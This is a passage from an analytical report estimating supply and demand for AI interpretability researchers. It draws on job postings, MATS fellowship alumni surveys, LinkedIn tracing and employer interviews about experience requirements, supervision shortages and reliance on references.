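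The number of postings also differs from the number of jobs. Some employers fill jobs without advertising, some advertise the same job more than once, and others hire several people through one advertisement. The data also include a few calls for expressions of interest, such as Anthropic's notice for managers, for which there is no current vacancy.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 63 AI-related postings a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, an increase of 67%. The real increase was probably smaller, because 80,000 Hours' staff had become better at finding jobs. The 3,654 postings over the full three years average 101 a month, which suggests that the rapid early growth did not continue. Most of the 2023 and 2024 postings were for people with one to nine years of experience, and few were for beginners. Senior jobs were also scarce on the board,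 but employers often told 80,000 Hours that they wanted very experienced people and may have looked for them privately.

In November 2026 the 80,000 Hours board listed 39 open safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If 37.1% of these 95 roles were in research, as in the three-year data, and a fifth of the research roles were in interpretability, there would be about seven interpretability roles. The real figure could easily be three or 15. The board's employer directory included Apollo Research (11 roles) and FAR AI (17) but not Goodfire or Transluce.

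### The experience employers ask for

A handful of recent advertisements show more clearly who could fill an interpretability post.

| Employer and role | Date | General experience | Interpretability experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, applied interpretability | 2025 | Machine learning engineering | Some hands-on work |
| Anthropic, research scientist | January 2026 | Strong research record in any field | Some work |
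| Anthropic, research engineer | April 2026 | 5 to 10 or more years of building software | None |
| Google DeepMind, safety team | July 2026 | Strong engineering; research experience for some roles | Not specified |
| Anthropic, infrastructure engineer | August 2026 | Significant experience with secure, large-scale systems | None |

Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* role is the closest match for a fellowship graduate. A fellowship can provide the interpretability work, but 12 weeks is rarely enough to build a strong research record. A physicist with several good papers and one interpretability project would meet both criteria, while a recent graduate with the same project might meet only one. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they lack some of the listed qualifications.

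Anthropic looks outside the field for its interpretability engineers. Its advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability* describes engineering and infrastructure as a bottleneck. Typical projects include a pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes of activations, and a system that lets researchers alter a model's activations while it runs. Neither this job nor Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* requires research experience. The software engineer would design secure environments for experiments on frontier models and manage large stores of research data. An engineer with eight years at a cloud computing company could be a stronger candidate for either job than someone who has done two interpretability fellowships.

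These posts complicate the comparison with supply. They count as interpretability positions, but many fellowship alumni can't realistically get them, and they also attract software engineers who aren't included in counts of interpretability-trained people. An advertisement is partly a wish list, so interviews would be needed to find out whether managers apply these criteria when they choose among candidates.

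Google DeepMind has been more flexible, though it has hired on a small scale. Its applied interpretability group, set up in 2025, was to start with its leader, Arthur Conmy, and one new colleague. New members would spend about half their time on research and half on putting known methods into use. A year later, Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, invited applications across all of the safety team's areas and wrote that some roles depend more on engineering than on research experience. Applicants may use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects most of those who refuse to use them to fail. People who learned to write experiments quickly with these tools during a fellowship may therefore do well. Fairly few candidates reach the main interviews after the first screening, and the process usually takes at least two months.

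Anthropic offered its interpretability scientists $315,000 to $560,000 a year in January 2026, and $350,000 to $850,000 by spring, according to a job site's copy of the advertisement. The top of the range rose by about half, but the bottom by only 11%. The rise at the top may reflect a shortage of the experienced interpretability researchers Anthropic most wanted, though competition among AI companies for all kinds of researchers could explain it just as well. Recent fellows are unlikely to be paid at the top of the range.

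It is hard to judge from these advertisements how long posts stay open, because large labs often keep one advertisement up while they make several hires. Anthropic was advertising the scientist role in both January and spring 2026, but it may have filled several such posts in between.

Newcomers can apply to Anthropic's Fellows Program, which is open to promising technical people regardless of previous experience. Fellows will need to look for a job afterwards.

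### Openings compared with newcomers

At 21% growth, McAleese's 122 posts produce 26 new ones in a year:

122 × 0.21 ≈ 26

The fellowships and other routes supply roughly 100 to 250 available newcomers a year, so there would be about four to ten for each new post. This overstates the competition, because people also leave existing posts. Nobody has measured how many do, so the table uses an assumed rate of 15% a year, taken from the hypothetical example earlier, and counts only those who leave interpretability altogether. It also includes the same calculation for the larger estimates of the number of posts.

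| | McAleese's count | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts at the start of the year | 122 | 200 | 340 |
| New posts (21%) | 26 | 42 | 71 |
| Posts that people leave (15%) | 18 | 30 | 51 |
| **Openings in the year** | **44** | **72** | **122** |
| Newcomers per opening, if 100 are available | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Newcomers per opening, if 250 are available | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

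Only one of these six combinations gives enough openings for every newcomer. The most likely ratio is about 1.5 to 3.5 newcomers per opening.

The job board offers a rough check on the figure of 72 openings. Of its 3,654 postings, 1,571 had a research tag, and 414 of those also had a policy tag. The other 1,157 research postings average 386 a year. If a fifth of them were in interpretability, the share in McAleese's staff count, there would be about 76 a year. The close agreement is partly luck, since the board misses some jobs and includes others vacated by researchers moving between interpretability teams. Still, it makes an annual figure of 20 or 300 look unlikely.

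The next table changes one assumption at a time to show how much each affects the result. The starting point is 72 openings, the middle estimate, and 175 newcomers, halfway between 100 and 250.

| Assumption | Values tried | Newcomers per opening |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 2.4 |
| Growth in posts | 0% or 40% a year | 5.8 or 1.6 |
| Number of existing posts | 122 or 340 | 4.0 or 1.4 |
| People who leave their posts | 5% or 25% a year | 3.4 or 1.9 |
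| Newcomers available | 100 or 250 | 1.4 or 3.5 |
| Newcomers who want an interpretability post | One-third instead of all | 0.8 |
| Openings that a newcomer could fill | One-third instead of all | 7.3 |

Of the quantities measured, growth has the largest effect, but the evidence for it is indirect. The 21% figure covers all technical AI safety organisations over 15 years, not interpretability teams in 2026. Goodfire has grown faster. Google DeepMind may add interpretability staff more slowly than other safety staff, because Farquhar and Shah expect a rising share of the safety team's effort to go into training current models to behave well and monitoring AI agents. If every team stopped growing, there would be nearly six newcomers for each opening, even if nobody lost a job.

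The last two rows matter as much, and they have opposite effects on the ratio. Fewer fellows compete for these openings than the total suggests, because many want to work in another part of AI safety or return to an earlier career. But many openings require years of engineering or a strong research record, so newcomers can fill fewer of them. If both shares were one-third, they would cancel out and the ratio would return to 2.4. We can roughly estimate the share of openings that newcomers can fill from the advertisements, but we would have to ask the alumni how many want an interpretability post.

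Even at a ratio of five to one, researchers trained in interpretability could all be employed, because they can take other jobs. Applying the same growth and turnover rates to all 620 of the technical safety staff McAleese counted gives about 223 openings a year, 179 of them outside interpretability. Someone who can train a probe can usually also test a model for dangerous behaviour or build a monitoring system, although fellows trained in those areas will compete for the same jobs. Others can take ordinary software jobs.

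## What happened to alumni, from surveys and career tracing

People have complained for at least three years that fellowships train more people than the field can employ. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) called this a real concern and replied, in part, that some alumni's projects were attracting funding. MATS has since surveyed its alumni twice, followed up with one group of fellows after their extension, and published several retention figures. Clay's LinkedIn dataset provides another retention figure.

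| Study | Date | People covered | Share working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey | Early to mid-2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% |
| MATS extension follow-up | December 2024 | 18 of 36 | 61% full time, 22% in part |
| Clay's LinkedIn tracing | Probably 2025 | 647, a third to a half of all participants | About 80% |
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | 2025 | Not stated | 80% |
| MATS, alumni from before 2026 | 2026 | Not stated | 75% |

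The definition of "working in AI safety" differs in nearly every row, so the figures are less comparable than they look. All of them cover alumni from every research area, not just interpretability.

### The 2024 survey and the people who didn't answer

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% described their current work as "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% as independent alignment research. One person (1.4%) chose AI capabilities, meaning work to make AI systems more powerful.

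The 49% includes internships, so it isn't exactly the share with jobs. MATS also doesn't say how doctoral students classified themselves. One respondent, who had returned to a PhD and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project, could reasonably have chosen either of the two alignment categories. Kidd had no separate figure for frontier labs, but he told a reader who asked for one that safety staff there generally chose the first category (*All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*).

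The capabilities figure was originally 7%. MATS corrected it after finding that it included two people from a later programme and two who had answered in September 2024, after the data for the statistics had been collected. Including the two late answers would make the figure three out of 74, or 4.1%. According to MATS, one of the three people worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, one worked on both alignment and pretraining there, and one worked on startups meant to improve AI safety. The last two could easily have chosen a safety category instead.

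More than half of the alumni did not respond, which is a much bigger problem than the choice of categories. If 72 people are 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni. The 49% and 29% correspond to 35 and 21 people, so 56 respondents were doing alignment work of some kind and about 85 alumni said nothing. The lowest possible share assumes that none of those 85 worked on alignment, and the highest assumes that all of them did:

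lowest: 56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36%

highest: (56 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 90%

| Current work | Respondents | Share of respondents | Possible share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment or control, including internships | 35 | 49% | 22% to 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 21 | 29% | 13% to 68% |
| **Either of these** | **56** | **78%** | **36% to 90%** |

Neither extreme is likely. If the people who didn't answer were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the overall share would be about 57%. If the 72 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing who didn't answer.

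People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. One respondent wrote that MATS had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community, and others who felt that way may have ignored the survey. But people with demanding new jobs at labs may have ignored it too. MATS said at the time that it was separately researching where every alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. Its later figure of 80% may come from that research. If so, the respondents were fairly typical, and the true share in 2024 was nearer the top of the range.

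Since MATS, 54% of survey respondents, or about 39 people, had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If all 39 gave details, that is 25 people, or about a third of all respondents.

This figure isn't a success rate for job seekers, because the other 46% includes both people who never applied, perhaps to finish a PhD, and people who applied widely and never reached a second interview. An accepted offer also doesn't have to be in AI safety, let alone in interpretability.

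### Three unemployed fellows out of 18

The best evidence of unemployment comes from the MATS extension that ran from April to July 2024. It followed the Winter 2023-24 programme, in which 44% of scholars worked on interpretability. Fifty scholars applied to the extension and 36 got in. They also had to find their own funding, usually a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two large funders of AI safety work. As a group, they were probably stronger candidates than those who stopped after the main programme.

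About five months after the extension, MATS reported that three of 18 respondents (17%) had not found work. It lists the percentage beside figures for the whole cohort of 36, so the 17% could be misread as six people. MATS doesn't know what happened to the 18 who didn't respond.

The unemployment rate for the whole cohort was between 8%, if none of the 18 people who didn't respond was unemployed, and 58%, if all of them were. Even if the respondents were a random sample of a large population, three unemployed respondents out of 18 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 41%.

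MATS counted any paid position as employment, whether in a company, a university or another programme that provided an income and professional contact. Even by this generous definition, the three people were still without employment almost half a year after their fellowship. That is too long to dismiss as an ordinary gap between jobs, but it is not extraordinary, since one lab's hiring process alone can take more than two months. MATS called these cases a partial failure of its support for departing fellows. It blamed inadequate backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, gaps in skill or experience, and a shortage of safety positions relative to the number of interested researchers.

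The other 15 respondents are harder to classify, because MATS gives two figures for people who joined organisations. One passage puts 6% at technical safety organisations, and another puts about 17% at established organisations. The numbers add up to 18 if the larger figure includes other kinds of job, such as the non-safety technical role that one person took at a frontier lab.

| Situation in December 2024 | Share | People |
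|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Established organisation | About 17% | 3 |
| New organisation they had co-founded | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| No employment | 17% | 3 |

MATS reported that 61% of respondents, or 11 people, were working full time on AI safety. By this reconstruction, at most four of them were employees or founders, so at least seven were independent researchers or doctoral students. The number may be ten, since the shares for independent research (33%), PhDs (22%) and technical safety organisations (6%) add up to exactly 61%.

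Few of these fellows had planned on this outcome. Near the end of the extension, 16 of them, mostly based in London, described their plans to MATS. About 43% named a job at an existing safety organisation as their first choice and 56% as their second. At least 60% worried about whether they were technically ready, and some of the fellows' concerns included the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs often ask for. A similar share worried about competition for the small number of jobs.

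When MATS compared plans with results, it found one clear success at a safety organisation, one founder who had carried out their plan, and two people who had started or continued a PhD as intended. It found no clear case of someone who had aimed for a frontier lab and got there, although several had tried, and at least one person who had hoped to was now unemployed. Frontier labs are only part of the market and five months is a short time, so these results are as consistent with competition for prestigious jobs as with oversupply, though such competition is a weaker explanation for the three people without any job.

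### What LinkedIn profiles add

A tracing study avoids unanswered emails because the researcher looks people up. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay estimated that around 80% of the 647 people in his dataset were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He compiled the figure quickly during a summer project and describes it as directional, not conclusive.

Clay used AI tools to extract information from the profiles, then judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. When surprised readers asked for his definition, he replied that he had none and had been "eyeballing it a bit". The dataset also includes people who were still on an AI safety fellowship, who are likely to look as if they work in AI safety. He did not measure retention one, two or three years after a fellowship, which would have separated recent fellows from people who'd had time to leave.

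Tracing people through LinkedIn also misses some of them. Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on their profile, an estimated third to half of the total. A former fellow who now works at a bank may be less likely to mention it than one at a safety organisation. If 80% of the people he found were in AI safety and they made up half of all participants, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If they made up a third, it could be 27% to 93%. The first range is slightly narrower than the 2024 survey's, and the second is wider.

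Clay pointed out that MATS had reported a similar proportion for its own alumni. The match is somewhat reassuring, but both figures include MATS fellows, who account for 218 of his 647 profiles (34%). Another 213 profiles come from GovAI, Talos, IAPS and Tarbell, which mainly train people for policy and journalism, and a high retention rate among policy researchers is not evidence of demand for people who can train probes.

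Clay's most specific figure is that about 4.5% of the people in the dataset, or around 30, worked at a frontier lab outside its safety teams. Some of them may have worked in policy, security or product roles rather than capabilities research. He gave no figure for people on the safety teams, where most of the labs' interpretability positions would be.

### MATS's fall from 80% to 75%

In 2025, MATS announced that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and it repeated the figure in its advertisement for the Autumn 2026 programme. A few months later, when it opened applications for Winter 2027, it gave a figure of 75% for alumni who had graduated before 2026.

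MATS may not have changed its definition. The two 2026 advertisements both use the phrase "working in AI safety/security" and differ only in the cut-off year. MATS's home page uses "AI alignment, transparency, and security" instead, but that phrase matches the organisation's full name, so it probably doesn't indicate a new way of counting. Another advertisement, for Summer 2026, gives the 80% for alumni in general and omits the cut-off, which looks like loose wording. However, MATS has not published its criteria, so it could have changed them without saying so. It also hasn't said whether independent researchers, doctoral students or fellows on an extension count as working in AI safety.

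The simplest explanation is that the second figure includes the people who went through MATS in 2025. About 303 people had taken part before then, if the rough total of 213 for the first five programmes is right and Summer 2024 added 90. Winter 2024-25 had 77 scholars and Summer 2025 had 98, which makes 175 more. If the older group stayed at 80%, the share in the newer group would have to be

(0.75 × 478 − 0.80 × 303) ÷ 175 ≈ 66%.

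A five-point drop in the overall share could mean that only about two-thirds of the 2025 alumni were working in AI safety, compared with four-fifths of earlier alumni. If "graduated" means finishing the extension, most of the Summer 2025 cohort would be excluded, because 75 of its 98 members stayed another six months. The newer group would then have about 100 people, with about 60% working in AI safety.

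This does not prove that the market got worse. Recent alumni have had less time to find a job, and some will have gone back to a degree they had interrupted. The older alumni's share may also have fallen. MATS used the same 80% in autumn 2025 and spring 2026, so it may not have recounted in between, and if the older alumni's share had dropped to 75%, the newer alumni's share would be 75% too. Publishing the rate for each cohort one year after its programme would settle the question, and MATS presumably has the records to do it.

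The kinds of employers these alumni work for are only partly known. In its 2025 announcement, MATS said that the 80% included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. If there were 303 alumni, 80% would be about 242, leaving at most 42 of them, or 14% of all alumni, outside these organisations. That is well below the 29% who called themselves independent in 2024, and would suggest that many independent researchers found a post within a year or two. However, MATS's list of organisations ends with "and more", so it might include universities or one-person startups.

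### A survey with an implausible column

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 of about 450 responded, or roughly 27%. MATS could match 106 of the respondents to its application records and analysed their outcomes by cohort.

The results table includes a column for work at a frontier lab, with values from 50% to 100%. These percentages imply that about 86 of the 106 respondents (81%) worked at frontier labs, which cannot be right. The same table lists about 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations, so most would have to be in both places, while the written summary below it gives a range of roughly 50% to 80% or more for safety organisations. The table also lists all four respondents from the Spring 2024 extension at frontier labs, but MATS's follow-up of that group nine months earlier had found one person out of 18 at such a lab.

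One possible cause is that respondents could list more than one employer, or named their mentor's. Of the 106, 33 belonged to the Summer 2025 cohort, which was still in its main programme or had just begun its extension during that quarter. A fellow working with a mentor from Anthropic might well have ticked a box for frontier labs. Whatever the reason, the column is useless as a measure of where alumni work, and the figures for safety organisations are also doubtful. These figures do not support the claim that interpretability fellows easily find jobs at the labs.

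MATS warns that people chose whether to answer the survey and that those who did were disproportionately engaged and successful. In the summary of the wider analysis, MATS recommends using the survey only as an upper bound on outcomes.

### Do interpretability alumni do better or worse?

None of these studies divides its results by research area, so the totals are consistent with a wide range of outcomes for interpretability alumni. Suppose that 44% of the 72 respondents in 2024, or 32 people, had trained in interpretability, as in the Winter 2023-24 cohort. Sixteen respondents were not doing alignment work, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been interpretability alumni, so between 50% and 100% of interpretability alumni could have stayed in alignment. At the same 44% share, about eight of the 18 people in the extension follow-up would have worked on interpretability, and between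 zero and three of them could have been unemployed.

A second difficulty would remain even if the results were split by research area. A retention rate for AI safety counts someone as a success if they wanted to do interpretability but ended up testing models for dangerous behaviour. That is reasonable for MATS, whose purpose is to supply the whole field, but it means that many alumni could have been forced to change research area even with a retention rate of 80% or 100%.

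The closest thing to a figure for interpretability alumni is a remark by Rob Wiblin in his 2025 interview with Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours. Wiblin said Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years. He thought seven of them were now doing important work at frontier AI companies and several others had important roles in government or regulation.

Seven out of 50 is 14%, but this isn't the mentees' employment rate, because Wiblin left out those at startups such as Goodfire, at nonprofits and at universities, which together provide more than half of the estimated 200 interpretability positions. He was speaking from memory in an introduction meant to impress, and had no reason to list everyone else. He also didn't say how many of the 50 were still being mentored, how many had applied to a lab, or whether the seven did interpretability once they got there. If ten were still being mentored,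 for example, the share among those who had finished would be seven out of 40, or 17.5%. Nanda is among the best-known mentors in the field and selects his fellows through a demanding process, so his mentees probably do better than the average interpretability fellow.

The remark supports the limited conclusion that, by 2025, a job at a frontier company was not the usual result even for people mentored by the head of an interpretability team at a frontier lab. Most people who start an interpretability fellowship will probably work somewhere else, at least at first.

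Better data may already exist. MATS knows which mentor each fellow had and has already sorted one cohort into research tracks. Clay offers his dataset to researchers on request, and adding each person's fellowship project to the 218 MATS profiles might take a few days' work.

### When is independent research hidden unemployment?

In the 2024 survey, independent researchers made up 21 of the 56 people doing alignment work. The share of successes is 78% if they are counted as successes and 49% if they are not. They were also the largest group in the extension follow-up. How their situation is interpreted therefore affects the overall picture more than the three people without any employment do.

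According to Rocket and colleagues, MATS's goals for its scholars include independent research as well as jobs at existing organisations and the founding of new ones. Counting independent research as a success is defensible, because some researchers have ideas that no employer would pay them to pursue. One respondent to the 2024 survey had about ten projects they wanted to do alone, starting with the quickest. Independent work can also lead to a new organisation that later employs others. Several respondents described starting research organisations, and one said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS.

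Other alumni were waiting for something better. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and had found living on short grants too stressful. Another called independent research grueling and lonely. Kidd has written that new researchers shouldn't feel pushed into competitive grant applications so early, and wanted to fund some of them for one or two years so they wouldn't always face a six-month deadline. That would make independent research a better job, but it might also prolong the wait for those who would rather be employed.

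The 2024 survey gives an indirect indication of how many were waiting. In it, 39% of respondents (28 people) said they would benefit from job recommendations, but only 16 respondents were not doing alignment work. So at least 12 of the 56 people whom MATS counted as working on alignment wanted recommendations too. They were not necessarily unhappy or actively looking, since employees also like to hear about better jobs, and some were presumably interns. Still, being counted as "working on alignment" did not always mean being settled.

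The extension follow-up gives more direct evidence. MATS noted that several people were between positions or continuing independent research while they looked for a permanent position, but it didn't say how many. The table shows how much that number could change the result for the 18 respondents.

| People counted as lacking a job they wanted | Number | Share of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those without employment | 3 | 17% |
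| Also half of the independent researchers | 6 | 33% |
| Also the other half | 9 | 50% |
| Also the two doctoral students who may not have planned a PhD | 11 | 61% |

The second row is the most reasonable guess. "Several" implies at least two or three people, and most of the fellows who considered independent research in the earlier survey worried about its stability, so it is unlikely that all six preferred it to a salary. If a third of the respondents lacked a job they wanted, that is twice the official rate. But the result comes from 18 people in one cohort, surveyed soon after the extension ended.

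Grants to alumni used to be common, at least among survey respondents. In the 2025 survey, 18 of the 20 respondents from the three groups between Summer 2023 and the Spring 2024 extension had received funding after MATS, compared with about 16 of the 63 from the 2025 programmes. This doesn't prove that independent research has become rarer, because older alumni have had more time to get a grant, and fellows on the 2024 extension had to find outside funding to take part, whereas MATS now funds the extension. That change in funding also makes unemployment harder to see, since a fellow who would once have been an independent researcher on a grant may now be recorded as still a fellow.

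PhDs are less likely to be hidden unemployment. Roughly 18% of the Winter 2023-24 cohort were already doctoral students when they came to MATS, and 22% of the respondents were in a PhD programme after the extension. With such small numbers the two shares are practically the same, so most of these people may have gone back to their universities. A doctoral programme also provides a recognised qualification and several years of income and supervision, which a four-month grant does not. A few fellows were unsure about committing three or four years to a PhD in such a fast-moving field, and some may still have chosen one because they couldn't get a job. For them, a PhD delays employment but is useful if employers want more research experience.

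Further fellowships are the most ambiguous outcome. About 7% of the MATS alumni in Clay's dataset went on to another programme. One reader of *Where do AI safety fellows go?* saw nothing wrong with this, since fellowships pay for a career change and some people need six months instead of three. This is true of someone who switches from theory to interpretability and has to learn to run experiments, but it is less convincing for someone who has already finished a long project. One worry that fellows mentioned to MATS at the end of the 2024 extension was whether another round of MATS was their best realistic option.

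MATS has lengthened its extension from four months to between 6 and 12, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. This gives fellows time to finish papers, which many need before employers will take them seriously. But someone who would have been unemployed five months after the programme can now be a funded fellow until month 12, and a survey in month five would count that as a success. Comparing the 17% from 2024 with a similar figure from 2026 would therefore be misleading unless both were measured from the end of each fellow's last stipend.

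## What employers said they needed, from interviews and surveys

Employers complained that they couldn't find people to hire, even while some fellowship alumni lived on short grants and looked for permanent work. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around the start of 2026, that hiring managers had told MATS they had money and a clear need, but that candidates were "not at our bar". Both can be true if job seekers lack something employers want. Most of the evidence about what they lack covers AI safety as a whole, and only a few employers have described interpretability hiring separately.

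### The 31 interviews of early 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people about the kinds of researcher that technical AI safety needed. They included funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts, so fewer than 31 were talking about their own vacancies, although Kidd later described the group as lab leads and hiring managers. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. MATS published a joint summary and did not count how many people held each view.

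The summary sorts researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who work fast and use each result to choose the next test. Connectors link theory to experiments and start new research agendas. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers or communicators. MATS gives Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, as examples of Iterators. Most interpretability fellows probably train as Iterators, because their projects are mainly experimental.

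| Employer | Type it most wanted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs' safety teams | Experienced Iterators | A long backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators with some experience | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | The founders can no longer manage everyone |
| Universities | Iterators, with more interest in Connectors than elsewhere | Academics value links to older AI research |

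On this evidence, interpretability fellows were learning the right kind of work, but the labs wanted people who had already done it for some time. The labs also wanted very strong software development skills in nearly every role. A lab's codebase is so large that many competent developers would struggle to navigate it. The smallest organisations asked for less experience, but they had little money.

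Few employers wanted Connectors, the people with new theories, although many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become one. MATS concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors. This is the clearest surplus in the study, and it does not include people who run interpretability experiments.

### Are seven people better than thirty?

One reader of the 2024 summary questioned whether employers' needs are a good guide to where another researcher would be useful. If 100 people already work on interpretability, the reader argued, they have probably done most of the easy projects, and each additional Iterator will achieve less.

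One of the summary's writers agreed that adding more of the same talent has diminishing returns, but thought they would set in far beyond 100 people. Interviewees typically asked for about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and only one or two Connectors. Each research agenda could perhaps absorb over 100 Iterators if there were enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. The same writer also argued that a team of five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in mechanistic interpretability than 30 Iterators.

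This comparison of seven people with thirty is a bold opinion. Elsewhere in the discussion, the same author estimated that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. By that estimate, the five Iterators and their manager would be worth 7.5 to 10 Iterators, so the Connector would have to be worth at least another 20. The claim is easier to believe if 30 Iterators without a manager or a research agenda would waste much of their time, for instance by duplicating each other's experiments.

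About 80% of the people in the hiring request are Iterators, so most of the jobs would suit people with that training. But the employer can't use the 50 Iterators until it has found the ten managers. A field can therefore need many more experimenters and still have few vacancies for them.

### Anthropic's need for managers and engineers

Another commenter objected that the summary understated two other needs, and cited Anthropic's interpretability team as an example. In the passage the commenter quoted from the team's research notes, *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), the team called managers its most important hire and said a lack of management capacity was likely to limit its growth. The post had been hard to fill because the team wanted someone with experience of a research or engineering environment who also liked managing people and believed in its research agenda.

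The commenter also stressed the importance of research engineers. The team had just published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which extracted millions of features from one of Anthropic's commercial models, and the commenter said this would have been impossible without engineers. In its 2024 advertisement for research engineers, Anthropic similarly called great infrastructure one of the best ways to speed up the team's progress.

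The MATS author replied that the interviews were compatible with both needs. One new manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a team needs far fewer managers than Iterators even when managers are the more urgent hire. Many organisations also promote managers from within.

By January 2026 Anthropic had no open manager posts in interpretability, so it had either met the need or stopped treating it as urgent. Candidates for future posts needed at least two to five years of experience managing technical teams, and familiarity with mechanistic interpretability was only a bonus. Base salaries for managers were $340,000 to $425,000, compared with $315,000 to $560,000 for the team's engineers and scientists, so by then the lab was not offering a premium for managers. Its need for engineers lasted longer, and in 2026 it still described engineering as a bottleneck.

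Very few recent fellows could have taken a management job at Anthropic. Each new manager allows a team to hire more researchers, which could have helped fellows indirectly, but Anthropic could also fill those research jobs with experienced people from other fields.

### The supervisor shortage of late 2025

MATS repeated its interviews in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman of MATS Research spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it describes the results as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. Most of the interviews concerned technical work.

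The main finding was that employers had too few supervisors. Even organisations with money to hire could take on only a few juniors per senior researcher before the quality of supervision fell.

A made-up example shows how this makes employers so selective. An organisation has money for six hires, and its senior interpretability researcher can spare ten hours a week to supervise them. A typical fellowship graduate needs five hours of help a week, so two would take up all of the researcher's time. Someone who can plan and check their own work needs only one hour, so the researcher could supervise six such people. The organisation will therefore wait for people who can work independently, and may leave posts empty for months. A second supervisor would let it hire two more typical graduates, but doubling the salary budget alone would not.

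Some managers have much less time per person than this. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 staff each, and that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. If that manager had ten hours to divide among them, each person would get about 33 minutes. Fast-growing teams therefore look for people who can soon lead others, which is a hard requirement for someone leaving their first fellowship to meet.

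Some larger organisations had a different problem. They had enough supervisors, but internal limits on headcount prevented them from hiring.

### Why employers rely on people they trust

A bad hire does more harm when supervision is scarce, so employers want strong evidence that a candidate can work independently. According to MATS Research, they valued direct experience of working with the candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had that experience, more than qualifications, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references helped little because nearly all professors describe their students as brilliant.

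In advice to newcomers that he updated in September 2025, Nanda also complained that references, especially American ones, are so inflated that he finds most of them useless unless he knows the writer or understands the culture they come from. A fellowship can help because the mentor often knows the people hiring.

This puts some fellows at a disadvantage regardless of their skill. A fellow whose mentor knows no hiring managers might do interpretability work as good as that of a fellow whose mentor knows five. Self-taught researchers may have no suitable reference.

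At least some employers once relied less heavily on references. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote that he had conducted perhaps 70 to 100 interviews in 2023 and was surprised by how well they revealed a candidate's ability. He thought personal networks helped a little but could not make up for weak skills. His confidence in interviews is hard to check because employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done.

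Hobbhahn also said there were far more good applicants than positions, which let AI safety organisations choose people who could contribute almost immediately. Employers in other industries expect to spend the first few months training new staff. Well before the interviews of late 2025, therefore, AI safety employers were already avoiding hires who needed training, although Hobbhahn attributed this to the number of good candidates and Teichman to the lack of supervisors. The two explanations are compatible, since a shortage of supervisors means fewer junior posts and more applicants for each one.

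Hobbhahn illustrated what impresses employers by comparing two applicants for an interpretability post. Both had a decent background in machine learning and interesting ideas, but only one had completed a three-month interpretability project with public code. That applicant had a large advantage because the project was evidence of skill, motivation and the ability to finish something. By late 2025, employers were telling Teichman that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who did well only under close supervision. Employers may have become more demanding, or such a project may have stopped setting candidates apart after the fellowships had produced hundreds of people with one.

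Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer than three months, while others preferred four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Employers also wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. These evaluations would require few resources and, if employers trusted the ratings, would help capable fellows whose mentors are not well known.

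### How AI reduces the demand for juniors

The people Teichman interviewed expected demand to fall within two to five years for junior technical staff who mainly run other people's experiments.

Much of a junior researcher's work is turning a senior researcher's ideas into code. For example, a senior researcher might ask whether a probe for deception still works when a model answers in French, and a junior researcher would collect the data, train the probe and plot the results. AI agents can now do much of this from a written description.

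Somebody then has to check the agent's work, because code can run without errors and still give a misleading result, for example when some of the test questions also appeared in the training data. Experienced engineers often notice badly designed code and tell the agent how to fix it. Employers said juniors were more likely to accept it, which led to tangled programs that somebody later had to rewrite.

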